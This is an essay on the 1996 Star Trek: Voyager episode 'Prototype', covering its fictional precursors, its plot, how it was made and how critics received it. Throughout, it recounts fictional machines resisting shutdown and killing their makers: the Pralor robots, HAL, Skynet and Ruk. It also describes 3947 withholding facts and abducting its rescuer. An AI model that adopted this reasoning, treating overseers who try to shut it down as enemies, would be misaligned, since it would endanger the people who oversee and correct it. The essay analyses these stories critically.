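# "Prototype": the Star Trek: Voyager episode about robot armies that killed their builders

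## Earlier stories of made beings that kill their makers

"Prototype" is an episode of the American television series *Star Trek: Voyager*, which UPN first broadcast on 15 January 1996. In it, an engineer builds a new robot at the demand of a stranded one, then learns that the robots killed their builders. Star Trek reviewers often return to that twist and to the earlier quarrel over whether a passing ship should help strangers it knows almost nothing about. The episode also touches on AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause grave harm, here mainly by acting against their makers. Theme Ontology's *Prototype story*, an entry in a catalogue of themes in fiction, lists "AI risk to civilization" as a major theme, but writers on AI risk have made little use of the episode.

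### The ship, the rule and the android

*Voyager*, which ran for seven seasons, follows a starship stranded in the Delta Quadrant, a region on the far side of the galaxy, decades of travel from Earth. The ship belongs to Starfleet, which explores for and defends a league of planets called the Federation. Captain Kathryn Janeway has no fleet to call on and no superior to consult, so her decisions about strangers' requests are final. Her chief engineer, B'Elanna Torres, is half human and half Klingon (a warrior people). Torres dropped out of Starfleet's academy and was a rebel before she joined Janeway's crew. Tuvok, the chief of security, is a Vulcan, a people who train themselves to put logic before feeling, and he is often the one who warns the others of danger.

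Janeway is bound by the Prime Directive, which forbids Starfleet crews to interfere in the development of other societies. The reasoning is that outsiders, however kind, seldom know enough to foresee what their help will do, and that a crew that soon leaves will not live with the results.

How far the rule reaches is less clear, and fans argue about it. In the comments on Keith R.A. DeCandido's review of "Prototype" for Reactor's *Star Trek* rewatch column (2020), the novelist Christopher L. Bennett read the rule narrowly. He argued that a crew may not impose its own solutions on a people but may give aid that the people ask for, as when the Federation helped the planet Bajor to recover from an occupation. Bennett traced the rule to the Vietnam era and the lesson that military intervention abroad tends to do more harm than good. A second commenter quoted Captain Jean-Luc Picard of *Star Trek: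 The Next Generation*, who held that the results of meddling with less developed civilisations were "invariably disastrous", and added that Starfleet does not hand over its technology just because somebody wants it. The two readings differ on whether a crew may help a robot that asks for help in making more robots. Both have support in the scripts, since different writers have stretched the rule to suit different plots.

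Data is Star Trek's usual example of a machine with rights. He is an android, a robot in human shape, and serves as an officer aboard the *Enterprise* in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994). In the 1989 episode "The Measure of a Man", a Starfleet scientist wants to take Data apart for study, and a hearing must decide whether Data is property or may refuse. The judge rules that he may refuse. In *Remembering Voyager's "Prototype"*, a piece for the official Star Trek site, Hoffman treats the *Voyager* episode as a second chapter of that story. Janeway grants from the start that the robots have the same rights as any organic species, so the argument is about whether anyone should help them reproduce. Torres tells the robot about Data. Regular viewers in 1996 therefore had a gentle, law-abiding android in mind when they met this robot, which is closer to the more dangerous machines of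 other fiction.

### From *Frankenstein* to the Cylons

Stories in which a made being asks for another of its kind go back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons it. When they meet again, the creature asks for a mate. Victor agrees, but tears the unfinished female apart for fear that the pair would breed "a race of devils" and endanger humanity. Much of the moral argument of "Prototype" already appears here. In both stories, a made being that cannot reproduce asks someone with the skill to help, and that person must weigh a sympathetic plea against the harm a new population might do to others. Unlike Victor, Torres finishes the new robot, and destroys it only after it has woken up.

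*Frankenstein*, the best-known ancestor of these stories, fits the pattern only loosely. The creature kills Victor's brother, closest friend and bride, but not Victor, who dies worn out from hunting it.

Reviewers have compared the episode to *Frankenstein* since it first aired. In the review *Prototype*, Tim Lynch (1996) found it "a bit heavy on the Frankenstein complex", meaning a story whose moral is that there are things people should not do or know. Lynch mostly complained that the premise had worn thin, and cited *Jurassic Park* as an example of how popular it still was. Twenty years later, the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* called Shelley's novel a "touchstone" for the episode.

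Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) is perhaps a closer match to "Prototype" than Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. It introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. A company manufactures artificial workers, who revolt and kill nearly all of humanity, including everyone who knew how to make more robots. Facing extinction, the robots order Alquist, the company's head of construction and the one man they spared, to recover the formula. The robots in "Prototype" are in almost the same position. They killed their makers, whom they call the Builders, they cannot produce the one part that would power a new robot, and they abduct an engineer to solve the problem. But Čapek's robots lose the secret through other people's blunders and their own violence, whereas the Builders deliberately prevented their robot soldiers from multiplying. Čapek also gives his robots a future when two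 of them fall in love. The episode's reviewers tend to compare it to Shelley's work rather than Čapek's, so the link to *R.U.R.* remains only a resemblance.

Isaac Asimov grew tired of robots that turn on their makers and in the early 1940s gave fictional robots three laws. A robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. The Avocado's review *You Talking Trek to Me?*, which also mentions the golem of Jewish legend, points out that the Builders left out the first law because a soldier that cannot hurt anyone is of little use. The same review suggests that the robots in the episode have only the third law, self-protection. That seems a little too simple, since they also have a war to win and give it as a reason for killing the Builders.

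After 1945, fiction increasingly portrayed killer machines as weapons that somebody had left running. Theodore Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" (1948) features a spaceship left over from a long-past interstellar war, with instructions to wipe out organic life. SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* lists it among the precursors of Fred Saberhagen's machines. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the United Nations side in a war with Russia releases killing machines that build and improve themselves. They devastate both armies, and by the end they have begun to design weapons for use against each other, which anticipates the robot war in "Prototype" better than anything in Shelley or Čapek.

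Fred Saberhagen popularized stories about weapons that outlast their war. His first Berserker story, "Fortress Ship", appeared in the magazine *If* in January 1963. According to Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* (2017), he planned a puzzle story in which the hero must fake a thinking mind to fool an enemy, and he invented the genocidal machines only to serve as that enemy. The machines proved more useful than the puzzle, and the series ran until 2005. In its backstory, an alien people builds intelligent warships, some as big as a small moon, to exterminate a rival. The warships exterminate the rival, then their own makers, and then set off across the galaxy to kill whatever else is alive. The cover of Saberhagen's *The berserker wars* (1981) calls them "the Frankenstein weapon that destroyed not only the enemy, but the creator".

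Saberhagen's extinct weapon-makers even have the same name as those in "Prototype", the Builders. Kirkus Reviews used the name in its review of the 1993 novel *Berserker Kill*, more than two years before the episode aired. Anyone who has read the novels before seeing the episode will probably suspect a borrowing.

Only one side built the berserkers, though, while in the episode the peoples of Pralor and Cravic each built an army, and the armies have gone on fighting without them. Berserkers have factories and can multiply freely, but the robots in the episode cannot multiply. Saberhagen's Builders died because they either failed to exempt themselves from attack or lost the exemption through some malfunction, whereas the Builders in "Prototype" made peace and tried to switch their soldiers off, and the soldiers then treated them as the enemy. This last difference matters most for understanding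 AI risk. The berserkers' target was badly defined, but the robots of Pralor and Cravic had a clear enough target and turned on their makers for trying to stop them.

The nearest older story to that part of the plot is Star Trek's own "What Are Little Girls Made Of?" (October 1966), in which Captain James Kirk of the *Enterprise* finds a lost scientist on a frozen planet, working with android-making machinery that a vanished people, the Old Ones, left behind. One of their androids, Ruk, still tends the machines. When Kirk prods him, Ruk remembers that the Old Ones grew afraid of their androids and began to turn them off, and the androids killed them. DeCandido, in Reactor, thought "Prototype" shared many themes with this episode, particularly the history of the artificial beings in each. The m0vie blog makes the same comparison and adds "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), in which a computer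 in command of the *Enterprise* defends itself against the crew's attempts to disconnect it.

The two sets of androids give somewhat different reasons for killing their makers. Ruk concludes that survival had to cancel out programming, so the androids broke their instructions when they killed the Old Ones. The robot in "Prototype" says its kind were following orders when they killed the Builders, because they had been told to destroy the enemy and the Builders had become the enemy. It also mentions survival, so its explanation partly overlaps with Ruk's.

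The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) has a similar idea. The ship's computer, HAL 9000, decides that the crew's willingness to shut it down endangers the mission, and kills most of them.

The Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica* came ten years later. In the original 1978 series, they are the machine soldiers of a long-extinct reptilian people, fighting to exterminate humans. Like the robots in "Prototype", they have uniform metal ranks, dead makers and a war that continues without those makers. Revolt against their makers belongs more to the 2003 remake, where the Cylons are former servants of humanity who turned on it. Green (2004), in *Prototype*, thought it "entirely predictable that these Cylons killed their makers". That is a fair criticism of the episode's plot, but it describes the remake better than the series that "Prototype" could have drawn on.

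By 1996 filmgoers had seen even the failed shutdown before, in *Terminator 2* (1991), where the defence computer Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators panic and try to shut it down. TrekToday's *Retro Review* judges most of the plot of "Prototype" predictable even for viewers who have never heard of the Terminator, the Cylons, Nomad (a murderous space probe from 1960s Star Trek) or Ultron (a robot villain from Marvel comics).

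### What the episode's makers took from them

There is little documented evidence that these stories influenced the episode. Memory Alpha's *Prototype (episode)*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia, collects what the production team told interviewers. Michael Piller, the executive producer who bought the story from the freelance writer Nicholas Corea, remembered a pitch about wandering into a war between robots. He thought it "a pretty corny idea" but bought it because he wanted an adversary that was not the usual humanoid alien. He mentioned *The Outer Limits*, an anthology series, only as proof that other programmes could manage robots. Kenneth Biller, who rewrote the script, spoke of a "hokey '50s sci-fi premise" and of Torres as a kind of mother to the new robot. Neither man named a particular novel, play or earlier episode as a source. Corea's reading would matter most, but the entry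 has no comment from him on where the idea came from.

Most critics compare the episode to earlier stories without claiming that it derives from them. The m0vie blog comes closest to saying so when it calls "Prototype" "a tired update of *The Doomsday Machine*", a 1967 Star Trek episode about a planet-eating weapon. It reads both episodes as Cold War allegories.

"The Doomsday Machine" is a reason to be cautious about inferring influence from resemblance. The episode, about a giant automatic destroyer, came out four years after the first Berserker story, and people have often said that it came straight from Saberhagen. Its screenwriter, Norman Spinrad, disputes this, as Skulls in the Stars reports. Since influence is disputed even where the resemblance is so obvious, the word "Builders" in the 1995 script of "Prototype" cannot prove much. It is an ordinary English word, and it suits the plot,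 in which the robot has to wonder whether Torres, an engineer, might be a Builder.

According to Memory Alpha, the spare parts on the table in Torres's workroom include an arm of Johnny-Five, the hero of the comedy *Short Circuit* (1986). Johnny-Five is a military robot that comes to life and refuses to let its makers take it apart.

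## The 1996 episode: its story and how it was made

### A robot adrift

The episode's first two minutes show only what the robot sees. The picture is black and white and keeps breaking up as the robot's power fails. *Voyager* appears from outside, then a transporter room (where the ship beams people and objects aboard), then the faces of the crew leaning in. According to Memory Alpha's *Prototype* entry, UPN put a message on its feed to assure local stations that the distortion was a special effect.

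Nobody aboard knows what the robot is. Tuvok has no particular evidence against it, but he calls it a potential security risk and suggests letting its power run out so that they can study it while it is helpless. Torres replies that they may never get it working again, and Janeway sides with her.

Torres and Harry Kim, a young ensign, establish that the robot has no organs and so is not a cyborg. It runs on a kind of plasma that the ship cannot supply, and its own plasma is leaking and contaminated. Torres tries thirteen ways of restarting the power source without success. Neelix, the ship's cook, refuses her a third pot of coffee and orders her to bed, but she is soon in sickbay in her pyjamas, discussing the problem with the Doctor, the ship's holographic physician. He compares the plasma to diseased blood and suggests a transfusion of warp plasma, the highly charged gas from the ship's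 engines. Torres objects that it would kill the patient, as one species' blood would kill another. The Doctor answers that physicians have occasionally altered blood cells to make such a transfusion possible. This gives Torres the idea of fitting relays to the robot's power module to regulate the warp plasma as it enters.

It works. The robot grips Torres's forearm, asks her politely to identify herself, and gives its own name as automated personnel unit 3947.

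### What 3947 asks for and what it leaves out

3947 tells Torres it served on a Pralor ship and was running an asteroid mining pod when the pod exploded, though it cannot recall why. When she mentions its new plasma, it asks whether she is a Builder. Torres takes "Builder" as an ordinary word and supposes an engineer might qualify. Lynch joked in *Prototype* that only she failed to hear the capital B.

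3947 then asks Torres to make a power module for a new unit. She asks why the Builders can't do it, and 3947 replies that they "no longer exist". She does not find out how they died. A viewer commenting at Jammer's Reviews, a Star Trek review site, thought the obvious next question was "Oh? What happened to them?"

By the time Torres takes the request to Janeway, she believes that the Builders made thousands of units, that a war killed the Builders, and that the surviving units are wearing out. This is almost true, since the units killed the Builders because they had come to see them as an enemy in the war. But Torres does not know who killed the Builders, that a second robot army exists, or that the two armies are still fighting. In his review for Reactor, DeCandido accuses 3947 of withholding important information from her throughout. 3947 never has to lie outright, because nobody presses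 it on the Builders' fate until the last act.

Janeway and Torres therefore argue in Janeway's ready room (her private office) without knowing the most important fact. Torres argues that the robots' inability to reproduce is a flaw she may be able to correct. She compares them to a species that has gone sterile and asks for help, and says the Prime Directive would not prevent the crew from giving it. Janeway answers that a sterile species would be regaining an ability, whereas the robots have never been able to reproduce. Giving them a new ability would be "the equivalent of altering their genetic structure". Lynch reports that the people watching with him responded with cries of "it's not a bug, it's a feature!"

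Janeway's other argument is that the crew knows "almost nothing about these creatures, or the race that built them", and cannot tell what a larger robot population would do to its own society or to others in the region. She objects to swooping in, playing god and moving on. In the harshest exchange, which the m0vie blog quotes, Janeway remarks that extinction is "often the natural end of evolution" and Torres asks whether she is willing to let an entire society die off. Janeway does not suspect the robots of anything, and her case would be the same if 3947 had told the crew everything and its history were blameless.

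Torres obeys and has to explain the refusal to 3947. It replies that the rule protects the evolution of species, but the units were built and did not evolve. It also notices that Torres disagrees with her captain. "I thought Lieutenant B'Elanna Torres was a Builder," it says, and she replies, "So did I."

### The kidnapping

*Voyager* finds the Pralor ship and arranges to return 3947. The ship's commander, unit 6263, is as courteous as 3947. In the transporter room, Torres gives 3947 a canister of warp plasma and repeats her instructions for looking after the relays. They shake hands. 3947 keeps hold of her hand, stuns her with an electric discharge, knocks down the transporter operator with another, and beams to its own ship with Torres in its arms.

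Torres wakes in a room full of robot parts, where 3947 tells her that she will build a prototype. It says it does not wish to harm her, and that it would be "inadvisable" for Janeway to provoke the units. Janeway has meanwhile demanded Torres's return and had no reply. She opens fire, hoping to make a hole in the Pralor shields just wide enough for a transporter beam. The robots' weapons are far stronger, and within minutes *Voyager* cannot move, its hull is breached and its life support is failing.

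Torres watches the attack on a screen and pleads that the ship is no longer a threat. 3947 agrees, but says that the units are programmed to defend themselves and that enemies must be destroyed. It counts Janeway and the crew who follow her orders as enemies, but not Torres. Torres points out that Janeway had 3947 revived over her security chief's objections. When this makes no difference, Torres gives in, saying "I'll build your damned prototype!", and the firing stops.

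This scene prepares the viewer for the later revelation. 3947 has just treated its rescuers as enemies because they acted against its ship, and it does not care whether they can still do damage.

### The power module and the prototype

Torres works under guard. She may use the ship's technical records, but she may not leave the room or contact *Voyager*. 6263 calculates that *Voyager* will need about 140 hours for repairs and wants the prototype finished by then, because it expects a rescue attempt. Chakotay, Janeway's first officer, independently estimates that repairs will take at least six days. 6263 tells Torres that she will die if she fails. 3947 tries to reassure her that 6263 is a command unit following its programming, and vouches for her effort.

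The robots can keep an existing unit going by replacing everything around its power module, but they cannot build a working new unit. Arms are interchangeable, and the robots can make more because they can duplicate whatever they see. Their copy of a power module matched the original in every detail but could not power a new unit. Torres works out that each module has its own energy signature, matched to one particular unit, so a copy suits only the unit the original was made for.

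3947 concludes that Torres has failed and prepares to report this. She proposes designing a standard module with a uniform energy code that would work in any unit, and 3947 concedes that there is "reason for greater optimism". How she does this remains unclear. Hoffman, in *Remembering Voyager's "Prototype"*, notes that the episode cuts away to *Voyager* here and never really returns to the engineering.

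The two grow friendly again as they work. 3947 is a maintenance unit, and no robot on the ship knows anything about design, so Torres tells it to watch closely and copy what it sees. She asks whether it will be the new unit's obstetrician. It asks whether the artificial beings in her culture are servants, and she hesitantly admits that most could be called that. When she tells it to cross its fingers, it bends them into position with its other hand.

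On the first attempt, the new robot begins to sit up and then shuts down. After an adjustment, it sits up, looks around, and announces, "Prototype unit 0001 is ready to accept programming." Torres is congratulating 3947 on becoming a father when something hits the ship.

### "We terminated the Builders"

The attacking ship and its robots are nearly identical to the Pralor's, apart from the robots' colour. Its commander, Cravic unit 122, orders *Voyager* to leave. Janeway refuses to go without Torres, and 122 warns her not to intervene. Her officers had been planning to distract the Pralor with a holographic image of another starship, but the Cravic attack now provides the distraction. Tom Paris, *Voyager*'s pilot, sets out in a shuttle.

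Torres learns the rest while the two ships fire on each other. The Cravic units' Builders programmed them to attack the Pralor. Torres knows that the Pralor Builders are dead, so she suggests that Janeway ask the Cravic people to call off the fight. 3947 tells her that the Cravic people are extinct too. She asks why the two peoples never made a truce, and 3947 says that they did. She then asks why they did not stop the units from fighting.

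"They attempted to do so," 3947 replies, and then: "We terminated the Builders."

3947 explains that once peace was in prospect, "the Builders no longer required our services", so they moved to terminate the units, and "in doing so, they became the enemy." The units are programmed to destroy the enemy, and 3947 adds that this is "necessary for our survival". The Builders did try to stop the fighting, and given what happened to Janeway, a ceasefire order alone might have made them the enemy, but the episode does not say so.

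It is unclear whether the Builders had begun shutting the robots down when the robots turned on them, because the published quotations differ by a word. Memory Alpha's version says the Builders "attempted" to terminate the units, while the m0vie blog's says they "intended" to, in which case the robots may have attacked before any shutdown began. TV Tropes' *Star Trek Voyager S 2 E 13 "Prototype"*, a fan-written list of the episode's plot devices, includes both accounts. One entry describes a failed attempt at deactivation, and another says the robots turned on their makers because they expected to be discarded.

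Summaries also differ on how long the war lasts. It lasts centuries in DeCandido's and decades in TrekToday's plot summary. The best evidence is 3947's age. The robot tells Torres that a Builder activated it and that it has been in service for 1,314,807 hours and 33 minutes, which is about four days short of 150 years if it means Earth hours. Memory Alpha's *Automated Unit 3947* accordingly puts its activation in 2222 and its rescue in 2372. At least one Builder was therefore alive 150 years before the story, so the robots cannot have been fighting on their own for longer than that. The war could have lasted centuries only if it had already been going on for a long time when 3947 was activated. 3947 doesn't say when the war began or when the robots killed the Builders.

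### Was the power module a safeguard?

Pleased, 3947 tells Torres that, with the prototype finished, the Pralor units will soon outnumber the Cravic and win. "My God, what have I done?" she says. She only now sees a reason for the mismatched modules, which is that the Builders did not want their soldiers to multiply.

Torres concludes on screen that the Builders deliberately made one part non-interchangeable as a safeguard, and the episode plainly expects viewers to accept this. It is still her deduction, since the Builders are dead and 3947, which knows nothing about design, does not confirm it. Her reasoning is good, because people who could make every other part interchangeable could presumably have done the same with this one. Lynch arrived at a similar idea. He found it implausible that Torres could solve in days a problem the robots had failed to solve for decades, and wondered whether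 the Builders had deliberately made them unable to see it. Jammer's Reviews and Hoffman simply treat the limit as intentional, and Hoffman calls it a "failsafe".

If it was a safeguard, it kept the armies from growing but did nothing about the thousands of units already in service, which were enough to wipe out both peoples.

### The end of the prototype

The new robot has been asking for programming throughout this conversation. When it looks up at Torres and asks again, she stabs it with a knife-like tool. 3947 knocks her down with an electric bolt and tells her that she will make another, but she refuses. 3947 reminds her that it told 6263 she was not their enemy. "I never wanted to be your enemy," she says, and apologises as a transporter beam takes her away. Cravic fire has opened a gap in the Pralor shields, and Paris has flown through it, directly between the two ships.

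The episode leaves open whether the robots could build more prototypes without Torres. 3947 stood beside her while she built the module, under instructions to memorise what she did, and one commenter at Jammer's Reviews suspected that the robots now had enough information for a head start. However, 3947's demand for a second prototype suggests that it cannot manage alone. When *Voyager* escapes, the two crews of robots are still shooting at each other and ignore the ship.

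In the last scene Torres and Janeway drink coffee in the mess hall. Torres tries to apologise for disobeying orders, and Janeway accepts that Torres acted to save the crew. Torres describes how the prototype looked up and asked her for programming. Janeway says that destroying it must have been difficult. Torres answers, "It was necessary," which is close to what 3947 said about destroying the enemy, though the writers may not have intended the echo.

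### Corny robots

Piller's fellow executive producers, Jeri Taylor and Rick Berman, doubted that the programme could make a robot look convincing, and Taylor did not much like the story either. Piller recalled asking them how the top science-fiction franchise on television could be unable to do robots. In the end, he said, "they sort of grumbled and went along with me on this".

The m0vie blog describes the dispute as part of a wider one between Piller, who was pushing for stranger stories and a faster pace in the second season, and Taylor, who was more cautious. According to a reply beneath the blog's review, Piller had left during the first season to develop another series, *Legend*. When it flopped, he returned to a writers' room that Taylor had been running in his absence.

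Nicholas Corea has the sole writing credit. Bennett notes in the comments at Reactor that this was Corea's only *Voyager* script, though Corea also worked on two episodes of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*. Biller, by his own account, was given the rewrite because he was free when the script had to go into production. The first draft is from 19 September 1995 and the final one from ten days later. Biller used the rewrite to develop the relationship between Torres and the machines, with Torres "kind of giving birth and then having to kill her own baby". The obstetrician and father jokes fit that plan. Roxann Dawson, who played Torres, said the script scared her at first because she could see it would be difficult to pull off. She came to see it as a story about Torres's mothering instincts, which Torres could face only through a machine.

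Jonathan Frakes, who had played the *Enterprise*'s first officer in *The Next Generation*, directed the episode. Many of his choices depended on the robot suits. The costume makers fitted separate vacuum-formed pieces over the actors so that they could move. TrekCore's *Prototype Behind the Scenes* points out that using one design in two colours, silver for the Pralor and gold for the Cravic, suited the plot and saved money. The production did the same with the ships. It also economised on actors by casting Rick Worthy as both 3947 and the Cravic commander, and Hugh Hodgin as both 6263 and the prototype.

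Worthy could barely see through the mask's two narrow slits, so he rehearsed where to stand and then forced himself not to look down while the cameras rolled. The mask also made breathing difficult, so he took a deep breath before each take. Frakes had to choose camera angles that hid the slits. The masks muffled the dialogue, and Worthy had to re-record all of his lines afterwards.

Biller thought the result justified everyone's fears. He liked the material about Torres as a mother but called the episode "real disappointing", because the robot looked like a man in a suit. "If he is a mechanical man, why is he wearing a suit?" he asked. He blamed the budget and the schedule, which did not allow for body make-up. Before the broadcast, Frakes told a convention audience that he was not keen on the episode. He considered the robots' design "corny", the word Piller had used for the original pitch.

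## How critics and viewers have read the episode since 1996

### Scores and reputation

The first broadcast had a Nielsen rating of 5.9, meaning about 5.9 per cent of American homes with a television had it on. Many of those viewers probably did not follow the series closely. Biller told Cinefantastique (1996), a magazine about fantastic film and television, that according to market research the average *Voyager* viewer watched less than twice a month.

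The magazine gave "Prototype" two and a half stars out of four. Its reviewer liked the opening and the closing space battle but found the repair scenes slow. The reviewer thought the script had "a compelling premise", a society whose weapons killed their creators to keep a war going, and could not see why it dwelt on Torres's feelings instead. Jammer's Reviews gave the same score and called the episode "inoffensively standard". Its reviewer complained about the stock battle scene in which the bridge shakes while Tuvok reads out falling shield percentages, and could name six such scenes from that season. Lynch gave the episode 7.5 out of 10 and thought it a surprisingly pleasant return after weeks of repeats.

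The episode's reputation may have risen since then. In April 2020, io9's *Star Trek: Voyager's Must-Watch Episodes* included it among nine picks from a season of 26. Two days later DeCandido gave it 7 out of 10 and called it an "excellent little sci-fi episode". The Avocado covered it in 2021 in a series on the best of *Voyager*, and in 2025 the blog The Armchair Squid praised it while acknowledging that this went against the usual verdict.

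The rise is doubtful, though. DeCandido's score is slightly lower than Lynch's from 1996, and io9 gave no reason for its choice, only a one-line joke about androids who want to procreate. The harshest reviews also came late. W.L. Swarts, in a 2007 review reposted in 2012, gave the episode 1 out of 10 and called it a thin idea stretched to fill an hour. In the 2014 Doux Reviews piece *Star Trek Voyager*, Juliette Harrisson gave it two out of four and found it "a little bit bland and unmemorable" despite its interesting questions. The m0vie blog wrote in 2016 that it was "not a good episode, by any measure", though an interesting misfire.

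Opinion of the robots' appearance has changed more clearly. It embarrassed Biller and Frakes, and *Cinefantastique* said the robots belonged in *Buck Rogers*. Swarts still hated them in 2007, comparing the mask to a plastic Easter basket sprayed silver. But Hoffman enjoyed their resemblance to the robot in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), and the m0vie blog's reviewer considered them perhaps the most memorable thing in the episode. The reviewer also noticed small dents in their faces, which suggest the robots have fought for a very long time without proper repairs. The cheap silver masks probably look better to viewers who no longer expect them to compete with the latest effects.

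### Two readings about war

The m0vie blog's reviewer reads the two robot armies as an allegory of the nuclear arms race and compares them to the enemies in "Let That Be Your Last Battlefield", a 1969 Star Trek episode in which the last two survivors of a dead planet keep fighting each other. Other details that the review doesn't mention also support this reading: the Pralor and Cravic ships are nearly identical, neither side can win, and 3947 wants Torres to give it a way to build more units than the enemy has.

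The parallel with nuclear war is loose in one important respect. People feared that each side's weapons would destroy the other side, but the peoples of Pralor and Cravic made peace, and then their own robot soldiers killed them. The Avocado's reading fits the plot better because it treats the episode as a story about the folly of arms races in general, where any weapon can hurt whoever wields it.

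The m0vie blog objects that the episode's Cold War allegory was "quite irrelevant to the world in which it aired", since the Cold War was over by 1996. That seems too quick, because the episode is about weapons that outlast a conflict, and the United States and Russia each still had thousands of nuclear warheads built for the Cold War.

The same review offers a second reading, better suited to the 1990s, in which the units are soldiers who refuse to become obsolete. It links them to the American military-industrial complex, President Eisenhower's 1961 term for the alliance of armed forces and arms makers, and to that alliance's search for a purpose after the Soviet collapse. The review quotes the historian Andrew Bacevich, who argued that the end of the Cold War removed the constraints on American ambitions. It also cites the growth of private military companies. It then partly withdraws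 the reading because the episode "lacks the depth necessary" to support it. The Armchair Squid accepts the comparison without reservation and asks what could represent the military-industrial complex better.

The military-industrial complex consists of people who gain money, careers or influence from preparing for war, and nobody in the episode gains anything. 3947's remark that the Builders "no longer required our services" does sound like a redundancy notice, but the Builders meant to terminate the robots, whereas a contractor who loses orders when peace comes can make something else. If the robots stand for arms makers, the episode gives arms makers a much better excuse than they have in reality.

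### Torres as a mother

Biller talked about motherhood, not the Cold War, when he described his rewrite to *Cinefantastique*. Dawson also talked about motherhood, and this is the only one of the main readings that people who worked on the episode are known to have shared. Her version was a little broader, as she thought Torres could be as excited about a robot as other people are about "children or other kinds of creation". The dialogue supports them both. Torres fusses over 3947 before it leaves, repeating her instructions, and later jokes about obstetricians and fathers. In the last scene Janeway tells her, "You gave that unit life."

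The m0vie blog's reviewer accepts that the episode is about motherhood but objects to what it implies. The robots, all played by male actors, cannot reproduce without a woman's help, and the result horrifies her. To the reviewer, this suggests that creating life without a mother and a father is monstrous, and the episode could be read as a horror story about gay parents, surrogacy or single mothers. The reviewer thinks the writers did this without noticing.

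Another objection is that the season repeatedly gives its women stories about motherhood. Janeway plays governess to two children in a holographic story, Kes has a premature fertility crisis, and two recurring characters have babies. In "Dreadnought", a few weeks after "Prototype", Torres has to stop a missile that she once reprogrammed and gave her own voice. The m0vie blog reads the two episodes together as a hint that her engineering is a perversion of her maternal instincts. Biller told *Cinefantastique* he had worried that viewers would see Torres destroying her own technology again.

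The complaint about the season is stronger than the one about this episode. Torres is happy when the prototype wakes, and is horrified only when she hears what the units did to the Builders and what 3947 plans to do with more units. She would have had the same reason to destroy the prototype if a man and a woman had built it together.

Other reviewers enjoyed watching Torres as an engineer. DeCandido listed six earlier episodes in which her technical solutions failed, a pattern he found tiresome, especially as she was the only woman among Star Trek's chief engineers. He was relieved to see her succeed here. In 2004, Green welcomed "a substantive story" about her. In TrekToday's 2015 retro review, Green called it a favourite Torres episode and particularly liked seeing two women scientists who could disagree passionately without disloyalty. Swarts, however, thought viewers learned nothing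 new about Torres.

### Was Janeway right?

DeCandido praises the episode mainly for showing what the Prime Directive is for. Viewers are inclined to side with Torres, who wants to help a dying people, but Janeway refuses because the crew knows too little, and the missing facts turn out to be terrible. Lynch made much the same point in 1996, adding that prudence alone would have led to the same decision without the Prime Directive. Hoffman also ends by admiring Janeway's instinct for the right decision.

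Bennett, commenting beneath DeCandido's review, was wary of stories written to prove that the rule is necessary, since they tend to "stack the deck". That seems right. A rule for acting in ignorance has to work reasonably well across all the cases a crew might meet, including those where the stranger is harmless, and "Prototype" is only one case, with facts chosen by its writers. If the Builders had died of a plague instead, Janeway would have made the same speech, and the robots would have died out despite being harmless.

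On Bennett's narrow reading, the Prime Directive may not have applied, and the real objection was that this particular change would harm others. Janeway raises that possibility when she asks what a larger robot population would do to the region. This is the best part of her case, and her comparison with altering the robots' genetic structure is weaker, because it would rule out the change even if it hurt nobody.

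Several reviewers found the debate over the Prime Directive dull, regardless of which side was right. *Cinefantastique* complained of "tiresome hemming and hawing", and Jammer's Reviews called the subject a cliché but preferred Janeway's argument to those in earlier episodes. The m0vie blog's reviewer considered the debate an abstract conversation about a fictional principle, with nothing at stake that viewers could recognise, and was also unimpressed that Janeway heavily violates the same principle in the next episode. Harrisson renamed the Prime Directive the "Prime Suggestion", because Janeway treats repairing a robot as exploration and helping it to reproduce as a violation.

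Swarts dismissed all the moralising as "ultimately pointless" given how the story ends. The refusal changes little, since 3947 abducts Torres and she builds the prototype anyway. Lynch thought that if Torres broke the Prime Directive at all, it was mainly by telling 3947 that most robots in her society are servants but one of them, Data, has rights. That conversation changed the units' view of the world, while building a robot gave them a material thing.

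### Killing the prototype

Torres destroys the new robot once she understands that it would let the Pralor units win the war. According to Jammer's Reviews, that prospect left her no option. A reader commenting there warned that robots able to reproduce at will could multiply "until the galaxy runs out of metal ore".

The fear of a Pralor victory is a weaker reason for what Torres does than it looks. Only robots are left to die in the war, so, as The Avocado points out, it now continues without loss of life. If the units are not persons, a victory for one side harms nobody in itself. The danger is to outsiders like *Voyager*'s crew, whom the Pralor units nearly killed for trying to get a kidnapped colleague back. A larger army with the same idea of an enemy would threaten anyone who came near it, and this seems the best reason for her actions.

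If the units are persons, a larger army would also mean more deaths among them, but then the prototype is a person too. Torres has treated the robots as living beings throughout, even asking 3947 how long it has been "alive", so Harrisson concludes that by her own standards she has "killed her own 'son'" to stop a war from growing. The prototype has hurt nobody and has not even received the programming that made the other units dangerous. A reader at Reactor described the act as murdering an innocent being "because of what it represents".

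The episode is inconsistent about whether the units are persons. Janeway says their rights are not the issue, and in the last scene she and Torres discuss how hard the killing was but not whether it was wrong. Torres tells 3947 that Data is the only sentient artificial being in her society. Harrisson noticed that this leaves out the Doctor, a computer program who had just helped her save 3947's life. The m0vie blog's reviewer suspects that the episode presents the units' extinction so calmly only because they are robots, and reads the mention of Data as a version of "some of my best friends are robots".

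The Avocado argues that the units are far from truly conscious because they have no moral sense, citing how cheerfully 3947 describes the death of its makers. This confuses moral sense with consciousness, since a human killer who feels no remorse is still conscious and still a person. Green comes closer to finding a mind in 3947, which seems troubled at having to treat the women who saved it as enemies. Green writes that it surely could have killed Torres at the end if it had wanted to, so "maybe there's hope" for its kind. But 3947 had a practical reason to keep her alive, because it wanted another prototype.

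The episode gives viewers even less to judge the prototype by, since it does little more than announce itself and ask for programming. Torres probably made the right choice, with a battle outside, an armed robot beside her and no way to take the prototype with her. Still, she may have killed someone, and the episode hardly addresses that possibility. One reader at Jammer's Reviews suggested building peaceful programming into the power module and giving it to both sides, but conceded that there was no time.

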